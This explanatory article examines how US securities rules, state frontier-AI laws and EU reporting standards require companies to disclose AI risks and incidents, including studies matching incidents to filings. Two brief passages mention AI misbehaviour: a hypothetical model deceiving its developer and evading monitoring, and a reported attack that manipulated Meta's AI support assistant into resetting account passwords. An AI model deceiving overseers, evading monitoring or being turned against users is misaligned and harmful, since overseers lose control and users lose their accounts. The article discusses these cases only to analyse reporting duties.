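# Mandatory corporate disclosure of AI safety practices and incidents

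## How corporate reporting works and where AI safety enters it

Mandatory corporate disclosure laws require companies to report certain facts about themselves to investors, the public or the government, either on a schedule or after certain events. In the United States, these laws have long dealt mainly with money. Since 2025, lawmakers in several places have also required the companies that build the most capable AI models to describe how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents.

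The public can read a company's general warnings about AI risk but may not see its reports of actual incidents, because different laws govern the two. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a publicly available prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If one of its models then caused a serious incident, California law would require Anthropic to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. That report would go to a small number of officials and stay out of public view, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, exempts it from the state's public records law.

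### The SEC and its forms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares, bonds and other securities. Congress created it in 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash, and built its work around disclosure. The agency requires companies to disclose the facts an investor would need, and it can punish false or misleading statements. It does not rule on whether a company is a good investment or whether its products are safe.

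A registrant is a company that must file reports with the SEC. Most companies become registrants by listing shares on an exchange or offering securities to the public. A company that raises money privately usually files no such reports, however large it is. Anthropic was such a company until 2026, and by the time it published a prospectus, CBS News put its expected value above $1 trillion.

Most of what investors see is in four forms. Form S-1 is the registration statement that a company files before first selling shares to the US public, and it contains the prospectus. SEC staff review and comment on drafts, and the company may keep early drafts confidential. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted such a draft, four months before outsiders could read the filing. Once public, a company must file a Form 10-K every year, with audited accounts, a description of the business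 and a section on risk factors, which are things that could make the investment lose value. Form 10-Q is a shorter report on each of the year's first three quarters, and it must update the risk factors if they have changed materially. Companies use Form 8-K to report news that should not wait for the next scheduled report, such as a merger, a bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive or a serious cyberattack. They usually have four business days to file it.

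In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*). The SEC had not adopted the proposal as of September, according to *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves*, a CHRO Association briefing for heads of human resources. Half a year is a long gap between reports for an AI developer, which can release several models in that time.

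The forms take most of their non-financial content from Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of matters that filings must cover, divided into numbered items. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* describes it as the central framework for the narrative parts of company filings, as opposed to the accounts. No item names AI safety. The subject comes in through items that the SEC wrote for businesses of every kind:

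- Item 101 calls for a description of the business.
- Item 103 covers important lawsuits.
- Item 105 covers risk factors.
- Item 106 deals with how the company manages cybersecurity risk.
- Item 303 includes trends that management knows about and expects to affect results.

A developer whose model has misbehaved in a customer's hands must therefore work out for itself whether any of these items covers the episode.

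The SEC is reviewing the list. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced the review in January 2026 and invited suggestions until April 13. Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026) calls the review wholesale. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review of Regulation S-K* (2026), Atkins complains that the regulation has expanded so much since 1982 that immaterial detail can hide what investors need to know. Because AI safety has no item of its own, cuts to the general items could unintentionally reduce what companies report about it.

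### Investors, the public and regulators

Anyone can download an SEC filing for free, but investors' interests determine what goes into it. The company must disclose a fact if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and harm to other people counts only to the extent that it might also hurt shareholders. Anthropic's risk factors follow this logic. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that this "could adversely affect our business".

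A law can require companies to report to the public whether or not shareholders care about the information. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, whether private or listed, must publish a safety framework on their websites that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Many developers had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature found that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

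Some information goes only to a regulator. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, run by the state's Office of Emergency Services, links to a portal where developers confidentially submit reports of critical safety incidents, SB 53's term for the events they must report, and periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Everyone else will have to rely on an anonymized, aggregated summary of what the office received, due each year from January 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, the office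 may have to keep that summary vague to avoid revealing who reported what.

New York and Illinois have followed California's design but send incident reports to different offices. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services and, as in California, are exempt from public records requests. In Illinois they go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Of the three laws, only California's is now in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

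An event can matter under AI safety law but not under securities law, or the reverse. Suppose a model deceives its developer during internal work and evades the company's monitoring, but nobody is hurt. If the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, SB 53 requires the developer to report it to the state. Form 8-K has no heading for AI safety incidents, so investors would hear promptly only if the episode fit another heading or the company chose to tell them. Conversely, if rumors of a safety failure cut a developer's market value by billions of dollars, the loss would matter greatly to investors. The California and New York laws count more than $1 billion in property damage from certain AI incidents as a catastrophe, but both exclude losses in equity value from property damage.

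### The main regimes compared

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and models on the European market and places special duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 applies to large companies of every kind. Its reporting standards have no chapter on AI, but they cover effects on consumers and end-users, including their personal safety. A company whose AI products raise serious concerns about these effects would report them there.

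| Regime | Main audience | Companies covered | Subject matter | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors | Registrants in any industry | Whatever is financially material, which can include AI risk | SEC; investors can also sue |
| State frontier-AI laws (California, New York, Illinois) | The public for safety frameworks; state offices for incidents | Developers of the largest models (over 10²⁶ training operations in California and New York) | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | State attorney general |
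| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Providers of such models in the EU; heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Systemic risks, including risks to rights and society; serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU sustainability reporting | Investors and the public | Large companies in any industry | Effects on the company's finances, and the company's effects on people and the environment | National authorities |

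The two sets of AI rules are more similar in method than in scope. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and finds that all of them expect developers to assess risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. They differ on which models and harms they cover. The state laws cover mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment.

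The tenfold difference in computing thresholds also affects how many models are covered. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These figures are probably too low, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they used and Epoch AI, a research group, has to infer it. This is a weakness of the threshold, because outsiders cannot easily tell which developers must report. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

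Securities law and the state AI laws also differ in who can sue. Shareholders who lose money after a misleading filing can sue, so a registrant has to consider private plaintiffs as well as the SEC. Under all three state AI laws, only the attorney general can bring a case for a missing or false report, so a person harmed by a model cannot use these laws to sue its developer for failing to report the danger, though other laws may offer a remedy.

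### What disclosure is meant to achieve

The oldest aim of corporate reporting is to inform investors. Investors who know that a developer's main product could face lawsuits or a forced withdrawal will pay less for the developer's shares, which gives the company a financial reason to reduce the danger. For this to work, reports must be accurate, comparable between companies, and short enough that the important facts stand out. Reports written for this purpose do not need to cover risks that would harm only people other than investors.

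Disclosure can also help outsiders press for change. Customers, employees, journalists and campaigners can hold a company to its published promises, or compare it with a rival that promises more. The California Legislature had something like this in mind when it wrote that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". For this to work, reports must be public, name the company, and cover the relevant facts whether or not they affect its profits. Readers must also be able to understand a technical document and have some way to influence the company.

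Regulators want early warning, so they need detailed reports quickly, preferably about near misses as well as disasters. Some of those details, such as exactly how a model got around a security control, would be dangerous to publish. Regulators also want evidence for future laws, which needs to be consistent from year to year more than it needs to arrive quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to gather facts while the question of stricter regulation stays open.

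These aims conflict, most sharply over secrecy. A company that expects its incident report to reach newspapers and plaintiffs' lawyers will draft it defensively, and will be tempted to decide that a borderline event was not reportable. That is a good argument for confidentiality. But if reports are confidential, nobody outside government can see whether the company reported an event or whether officials acted on the report, so outsiders cannot press either to do better. SB 53 makes documents about general practices public and keeps reports of individual incidents confidential. The aims also conflict over how much to report. If companies told investors about every near miss that a safety regulator would want to see, their filings would have the clutter that Atkins complains about.

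Congress has tried using investor filings for purposes that have little to do with investing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was mostly a response to the 2008 financial crisis, but three of its sections dealt with armed conflict, workplace safety and corruption. These sections are the closest precedents for mandatory reporting on AI safety, and researchers have had years of filings to study. Section 1502 requires registrants whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to disclose whether those minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where their sale had helped fund armed groups. Section 1503 requires registrants that operate mines in the United States to report safety violations, penalties and deaths at those mines in their SEC filings. Section 1504 requires registrants that extract oil, gas or minerals to disclose what they pay governments for the right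 to do so.

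## Materiality: which AI risks investors must be told about

A registrant can lawfully omit a known danger of its products from its filings if the danger is not material. The Supreme Court defined materiality in two corporate takeover cases, decided long before investors could buy shares in AI developers.

### The legal test

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), TSC's board had asked shareholders to approve a sale of the company to National Industries, which already owned about a third of it. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the papers for the vote disclosed too little about the extent of National's control. A lower court had ruled that companies must disclose any fact a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found this too broad, because managers who feared lawsuits would disclose trivia. It held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial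 likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, meaning that it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the SEC's chairman cites the opinion's warning about an avalanche of immaterial information as a reason to shorten the disclosure rules.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the TSC test to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was in talks with another company. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger became public sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude, weighed in light of the company's activity as a whole. Merger talks can therefore be material even when they are likely to fail, because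 a merger is such a large event for the company. The Court also noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, so a company must disclose a danger only if the danger is material and a rule calls for the information.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that AI risk researchers also weigh probability against magnitude. But those researchers usually count harm to everyone, whereas courts and the SEC have generally asked how an event would affect the investment's value.

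### How the test works in a filing

With no AI item in Regulation S-K, a danger from a model has to fit under one of the general ones.

Item 105 has the widest reach. It calls for companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and it discourages warnings that would apply to any company. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, as Anthropic's 93-page discussion is, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

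Item 101, the description of the business, covers the material effects of complying with government regulation. A developer would mention California's SB 53 there if the cost of compliance were material.

Item 303, which governs management's discussion of results, covers trends and uncertainties that are known to management and reasonably likely to have a material effect. The SEC places "reasonably likely" between "remote" and "more likely than not". A disaster with a 0.5% annual chance would probably count as remote, so any disclosure of it would belong in the risk factors section instead.

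Item 103 covers material lawsuits, including those the company knows a government authority is considering. A company may usually leave out a claim for damages of less than 10% of its current assets (cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year). This is one of the few numerical cut-offs in this area. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $164 billion of current assets at the end of 2024, so it could have left out a claim for $16 billion.

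Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under Item 105, the company would probably warn that bad actors could misuse its models. Item 303 would apply if management expected the finding to delay the release and cut revenue, and Item 103 would apply if somebody sued. No item specifically requires disclosure of the test result. The company would have to disclose it only if the result was material and one of these items required it, or if leaving it out made another statement misleading.

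### A worked example

The general test of materiality has no numerical threshold. Accountants often treat errors below 5% of a figure such as profit as too small to matter, but SEC staff warned in 1999 that companies cannot rely on that rule of thumb alone. Calculations can still help show which risks tend to count as material, and the ones below use invented figures.

A developer worth $1.75 trillion might face a 0.5% chance each year of an incident costing it $50 billion in damages, fines and lost sales. Its expected loss would be $250 million a year, or about 0.014% of its value. This one-year figure understates shareholders' exposure, because they also bear losses in later years. But even if the risk continued forever, the expected losses would be worth about $3.1 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. That is 0.18% of the company's value, which an investor could reasonably ignore.

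Courts do not require anyone to multiply the two numbers, however, and a cautious investor might care more about the $50 billion than about the average. If the company earned $20 billion a year, the incident would wipe out two and a half years of profit. Lawyers could cite that loss to argue for disclosure, or cite the tiny chance of the incident to argue against it.

If a company worth $5 billion carries the same risk, its shareholders cannot lose more than $5 billion, however large the damage, because limited liability means they do not owe the company's debts. The table assumes that this smaller company has no insurance and can pay victims $5 billion before it fails.

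| | Company worth $1.75 trillion | Company worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the incident | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Most that shareholders can lose from it | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss to shareholders, per year | $250 million | $25 million |
| The same, as a share of the company's value | 0.014% | 0.5% |
| Expected claims left unpaid, per year | None | $225 million |

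The smaller company's shareholders have more reason to want a warning, since their expected loss is 35 times larger as a share of what they own. But damage beyond $5 billion would not add to their loss, even if the total reached $500 billion.

Some harm never reaches the company's accounts, even when the company can pay. Suppose the larger developer's incident does $500 billion of harm worldwide, and the company bears only $50 billion of it. The other $450 billion falls on people outside the company, so the calculation that decides materiality omits it. Its expected value is $2.25 billion a year, nine times the figure that shareholders would calculate.

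### Whether harm to others comes back to the company

Defenders of financial materiality reply that a company that hurts people will eventually lose money over it, so a rule about the company's losses will also reveal the harm. Anthropic follows this reasoning in its prospectus. It warns that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News. Four things must be true for this argument to show that no separate rule is needed.

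Companies do not always have to pay for the harm they cause. Some are being sued. In May 2025, a US court allowed a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide, which a chatbot's messages had allegedly encouraged, to proceed. Strauss and colleagues cite this case and a law firm's count of 92 AI lawsuits in the United States. But victims can sue only if they know what hurt them, and someone who loses savings to a scam email will rarely find out which model wrote it, or whether any model did. A company may also go bankrupt before it has paid. In the extreme case that Anthropic's prospectus mentions, a threat to humanity's existence, there might be nobody left to bring a claim.

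The payment must also be large for the company that makes it. A verdict that would ruin a start-up may be too small for Alphabet to mention, though the injury is the same. The best answer to this objection is that lost reputation can cost a company more than a court award. That answer works when the victims are customers, or when customers care enough about the victims to leave, but it is weaker when a business buys a model that works well for its own purposes and the harm falls on strangers.

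Managers must be able to foresee the cost. They can consult decades of records on car crashes or factory fires, but nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by advanced AI models. If the probability in the example were 5% instead of 0.5%, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion a year; at 0.05%, it would be $25 million. Managers who would rather not alarm investors can choose the low estimate in good faith, and an outsider would struggle to prove them wrong.

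Finally, the disclosure must include information about the harm. A warning that misuse could hurt the business can meet investors' need to know about the financial risk without disclosing who might be hurt, how likely that is or what the company's tests found. The cost of a lawsuit may also appear in filings years after the injury, too late for people to avoid the product.

Another reply is that a diversified investor, such as a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies, would lose money if one developer's model damaged the rest of the economy, so it has a financial reason to care about harm outside that developer. This is a good argument about what such investors should ask for, but courts have not based the materiality test on them. The argument also leaves out harm that does not reduce the value of any listed company.

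The argument is most convincing when a solvent company's product injures identifiable customers. It is least convincing for the risks that SB 53 and similar laws address, which are rare disasters that would cost more than the developer could pay.

### Double materiality in the European Union

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses a standard called double materiality. A company must report a subject if either the subject could materially affect the company's finances or the company has a material effect on people or the environment. In the worked example, the $450 billion of outside harm would count even if shareholders lost nothing.

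Under the reporting standards that the European Commission adopted in 2023, a company judges harm it has already done to people by how grave, how widespread and how hard to put right it is. For harm that might happen, the company also considers likelihood, but severity takes precedence where human rights are at stake. A company therefore could not dismiss a small chance of mass deaths just because the expected number of deaths is low.

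None of the twelve standards is about AI. Two set general requirements, five deal with the environment, one deals with business conduct, and four deal with groups of people: the company's own workforce, workers in its supply chain, affected communities, and consumers and end-users. The consumer standard covers health and safety, privacy and the protection of children, so it fits a chatbot that harms its users, but it fits less well when someone uses a model to attack people who have never used it. A company must add its own disclosures on any material subject that the standards do not cover well. But the company itself decides what is material, and no AI standard requires a developer that thinks catastrophe very unlikely to explain why.

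The directive also covers far fewer companies than originally planned. As adopted in 2022, it was due to reach around 50,000, including any large company that met two of three tests: more than 250 employees, €40 million in revenue or €20 million in assets. In 2025 the EU postponed reporting for most of them. Amendments adopted in February 2026 limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue, with separate sales thresholds for groups based outside the EU. EU lawmakers made the cuts to reduce the cost of reporting, which critics had always called the main weakness of double materiality. The new limits suit AI poorly because a developer can train a very capable model with a few hundred employees, and so be exempt.

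### Whether annual reports need an AI section

The American debate has stayed within financial materiality. It concerns whether companies need more specific instructions on how to apply the test to AI.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act to advise the agency on investors' interests, took up the question at a panel in March 2025. Companies did not know exactly what the SEC expected of them, according to Sherman and Lewin (2025), in *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. On December 4 the committee voted for a recommendation by 14 to 2, with two abstentions, the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record. It proposed that companies should:

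- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
- disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does;
- report separately, where material, on how AI affects their internal operations and their consumer-facing products.

The committee complained that AI disclosures are uneven and hard to compare. It cited figures showing that 60% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, see AI as a material risk, while 40% provide AI-related disclosures and 15% describe board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first two figures are consistent only if a warning without details does not count as a disclosure. The committee blamed the lack of an agreed definition of AI, the shortage of SEC guidance and uncertainty about materiality, which leads some companies to overstate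 their use of AI and others to underreport it.

The committee recommended adding guidance to existing items of Regulation S-K, including 101, 103, 106 and 303, rather than creating a new part, and giving companies up to a year to prepare. One option would let each company write its own definition of AI, which would make the filings clearer but not much easier to compare. Most of the examples concern businesses that use AI, and include job cuts and retraining, airlines that set prices with AI, and medical firms that face new regulation because of it. A frontier developer could follow the recommendation closely and still disclose little about dangerous capabilities.

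Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project go further. They want the SEC to begin with guidance, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011, long before it wrote binding rules. The guidance would give examples of material AI incidents, such as systemic model failures, major outages and important changes to safety guardrails. It would also list measurements that should prompt a closer look, including how often a model produces harmful output or how often users get around its restrictions, though neither would make an event material by itself. The project also proposes a new AI item on Form 8-K and a standing AI section in Form 10-K, where a company would describe how it tests and monitors its systems, how it introduces changes, who is accountable and which outside suppliers it depends on. Machine-readable labels would let analysts compare companies' answers.

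An AI section would bring some safety practices into annual reports, which a general request for risk factors does not reliably do. A company can warn about misuse without saying whether it tests for it, but that would be harder under a heading on testing. The project argues that the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which combined annual reporting with incident reports, has made disclosures more timely and comparable. It also credits strong enforcement, so the result may not carry over to an AI section that the SEC does not enforce. The plan deliberately ties reporting to effects on operations, customers, compliance or financial results, not to a model's capabilities, so a developer might not have to report a dangerous capability that it found and contained before release.

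Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, argued on the day of the committee's vote that existing rules already cover AI's effect on a company's results, risks and business model. He urged the SEC not to write prescriptive requirements "for every 'new thing' that affects a business". Crowell & Moring report that Hester Peirce, another commissioner, questioned whether the agency should "force conformity" when industries use AI so differently. The agency can also press for detail without a new rule. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes letters in which SEC staff asked companies to say more about how they develop, validate and govern their AI. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency would act against inaccurate disclosures, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in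 Focus* (2026).

Atkins's concern about checklists is reasonable, because a mandatory section can fill up with standard wording as easily as a list of risk factors can, and a definition of AI written today may soon be out of date. But his position depends on companies judging materiality well without more help, and the committee had found that many are unsure how to. Strauss and colleagues observe that the market cannot settle the matter either, because share prices reflect only the information that investors already have.

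The SEC has not adopted the committee's recommendation. Its planned changes to the business, risk and governance items of Regulation S-K are still to come, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Financial Innovation*, Atkins also objected to rules that make a company either follow a governance practice or explain why it does not. He called this "regulation by shaming" and said the SEC should not do it without a clear instruction from Congress.

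Two Democratic and two Republican senators have now proposed such an instruction. Their AUDIT AI Act, introduced on November 19, 2026, would give the SEC 180 days to write AI disclosure rules. *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that public companies would have to say whether they have an AI governance policy and a board committee devoted to AI, explain why if they do not, and publish any policy they have. Companies with significant exposure to AI would add a standard risk section to their annual reports, covering reliance on other companies' models, dependence on a few suppliers of computing power, unstable costs, liabilities from data licensing and reliance on foreign models. These are all financial or supply risks, and a developer could address them without mentioning the people its models might harm.

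## What companies' filings say about AI risk

The share of US public companies that mentioned AI among the risk factors in their annual reports rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reached these figures by searching more than 30,000 Form 10-K filings, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The researchers read a random sample of 385 of the 110,000 matches and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

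Many of the companies that warn about AI do not describe it as part of their business. For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description, while only 7% mentioned it in the business description but not in the risk factors. Banks and real estate companies, for example, warn about AI more often than they describe using it. They may be worried about fraudsters who use AI, or about rivals who use it better. These figures do not separate those worries from a developer's concern that its own model will hurt someone.

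The warnings are also short, averaging 2.7 distinct sentences per company. The researchers read 444 sentences closely, from 50 companies that included the ten largest US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies also wrote about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, all of which can hurt outsiders, but many passages were generic or left out what the company was doing about the risk. Fifty companies is a small sample, and the larger count shows only that a company used certain words, so a company that copies a competitor's sentence counts the same as one that reports a failed test of its own product.

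### Checking warnings against incidents

A better test of a warning is whether it covers what later goes wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' filings with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system had contributed to harm. The incidents came from three public databases, which rely on media coverage, and the 18,229 filings came from 328 registrants that had provided or used the systems involved.

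An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident record one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or a system failing at its task. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that combines 74 earlier frameworks. The model then applied the same labels to the passages about AI in the companies' risk factors. A human coder independently labeled 100 incidents and 100 passages, and these labels closely matched the model's.

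The researchers excluded most incidents from the comparison. In 6,771 of them, no company that files with the SEC had provided or used the system, so the results don't cover developers that were private throughout, such as OpenAI. Another 329 involved an SEC registrant that lacked a suitable filing either before or after the incident. The researchers sorted the remaining 1,901 by whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report. Reporting the incident itself on a form for current events, such as Form 8-K, also counted as disclosure after the incident.

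| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a graduate student who had asked for homework help to "please die". Alphabet's Form 10-K from January 2024 had warned that its AI work could lead to "harmful content", in a list with inaccuracies, discrimination and other problems. The next Form 10-K repeated the warning, so the incident counts as covered. The one item Alphabet added to the list, violation of rights of publicity, was unrelated to what Gemini wrote.

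In the other case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet did not mention damage to the supply of information as a risk of its AI in its filings before or after the incident, so the incident counts as missed.

As the Gemini case shows, an incident can count as covered even if the company's warning is only two words in a list. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models recheck 94 covered incidents against the matching warnings. Each model found that the warning described the right kind of harm in 89 cases, but in 38 or 43 of those, depending on the model, the warning was only about the company's AI in general or a different system. Tesla's warnings were usually specific, because its filings describe crashes with its Autopilot driver-assistance feature on. By one model's count,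 Alphabet had a specific warning for only 5 of 27 incidents.

The 50% that companies disclosed is therefore closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Even if any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosing the risk, companies missed 26% of the incidents.

### The harms that filings leave out

Filings covered some kinds of harm far better than others. Companies disclosed the risk type, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, which include security flaws, false information and unreliable products. They did so for 2% of what the study calls social system harms (damage to the information people share, disinformation and mass surveillance, and the concentration of power), missing 165 of 169 incidents. Discrimination and privacy incidents fell in between, and companies missed more than half of them.

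Chance could produce a gap like this. Some companies list many risks and others list none, so if the companies with long lists also happened to have most of the system failures, filings would seem to warn of system failures more often than other harms. The researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, a thousand times. Suppose a company has one system failure and one social harm in the same year, and its filing warns only of system failures. In the real data, the company disclosed only the first in advance. After shuffling, each incident has an even chance of being labeled a system failure, the risk the filing warned of.

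If the gap arose only because different companies had different kinds of incidents, shuffling would leave it unchanged. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. So companies disclosed system failures only slightly more often than their general habits would suggest, and social harms far less often. The pattern also holds within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

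Allmendinger and colleagues think this depends on whether the people harmed can make the company pay. A person who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or stop buying, which makes discrimination a financial risk for the company. Hardly anyone can sue over public debate becoming less reliable. Fraud also fits this explanation. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system, as when scammers ran deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

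This is the best evidence so far on the claim that harm to others eventually shows up in a company's accounts and so in its filings. It weakens the claim but does not refute it, because the researchers observed disclosures and not costs. A missed incident may have cost the company nothing, in which case financial materiality worked as intended, though the public learned nothing. Or it may have cost the company a good deal, which it failed to disclose. The study cannot distinguish between these cases, and the researchers caution that a missed incident is not proof of a legal breach.

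A company's size also affects what it discloses. In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no harm from AI. For a company that large, one such accident is probably immaterial. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents.

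The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is partly a real improvement, since companies now name more kinds of risk. But the number of missed incidents has stayed at around 25 to 35 a quarter, and the share fell because the number of disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Companies still miss almost all social harms, 96% since 2024 compared with 99% before.

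Companies did not start warning because of their own accidents either. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company disclosed a type of risk for the first time. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Companies seem to have written about the risks that were being widely discussed. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Early warnings in filings were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to begin with similar guidance on AI, such as the one from Strauss and colleagues.

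### What companies say after an incident

Companies rarely tell investors about specific AI incidents. They reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the matching study, or 1.7%. In 845 cases, the company already had a warning that covered the risk. Companies left that warning unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% they reworded it without adding anything about the risk. Only 23 revisions mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla revised its warning to name its Full Self-Driving feature.

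Meta's filings show how little a revision can tell investors. In April 2026 hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to reset Instagram passwords and took over accounts, including one from the Obama White House. Meta had already warned in its annual report that its AI projects "may introduce" additional vulnerabilities. In its quarterly report of April 30, it changed this to "have introduced" and added a mention of AI agents, but did not acknowledge the attack. The hacking had begun only 13 days earlier, so Meta may have written the passage before it understood what had happened. An investor comparing the two reports would have had no way of knowing whether an incident had prompted the change.

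Form 8-K is meant for news of this kind, but companies mostly use it for other things. Strauss and colleagues studied what companies announce about AI in 7,856 Form 8-K filings and found that about two thirds reported positive news. In the matching study, companies' current reports contained 9,974 passages that mentioned AI, and only 231 of those named a type of harm. This is to be expected under the rules, since companies have good commercial reasons to announce new AI products quickly and no heading on the form requires them to announce an AI failure.

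A collection of Form 8-K filings can show the balance of good and bad news among the things companies chose, or had, to announce, but not how many failures they left out. The matching study can include undisclosed failures because it starts from incidents rather than filings, but only if journalists or researchers had heard of them. Neither method can find incidents that never became known outside the company, but confidential reports to a regulator would add them.

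### Anthropic's prospectus

A frontier developer's prospectus is a better place than the incident databases to see whether companies warn about possible catastrophes, because the databases contain only harms that have already happened. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on October 26, the risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages.

On the cover of its filing, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That duty concerns how they run the company and does not change the materiality test for what goes into the filing.

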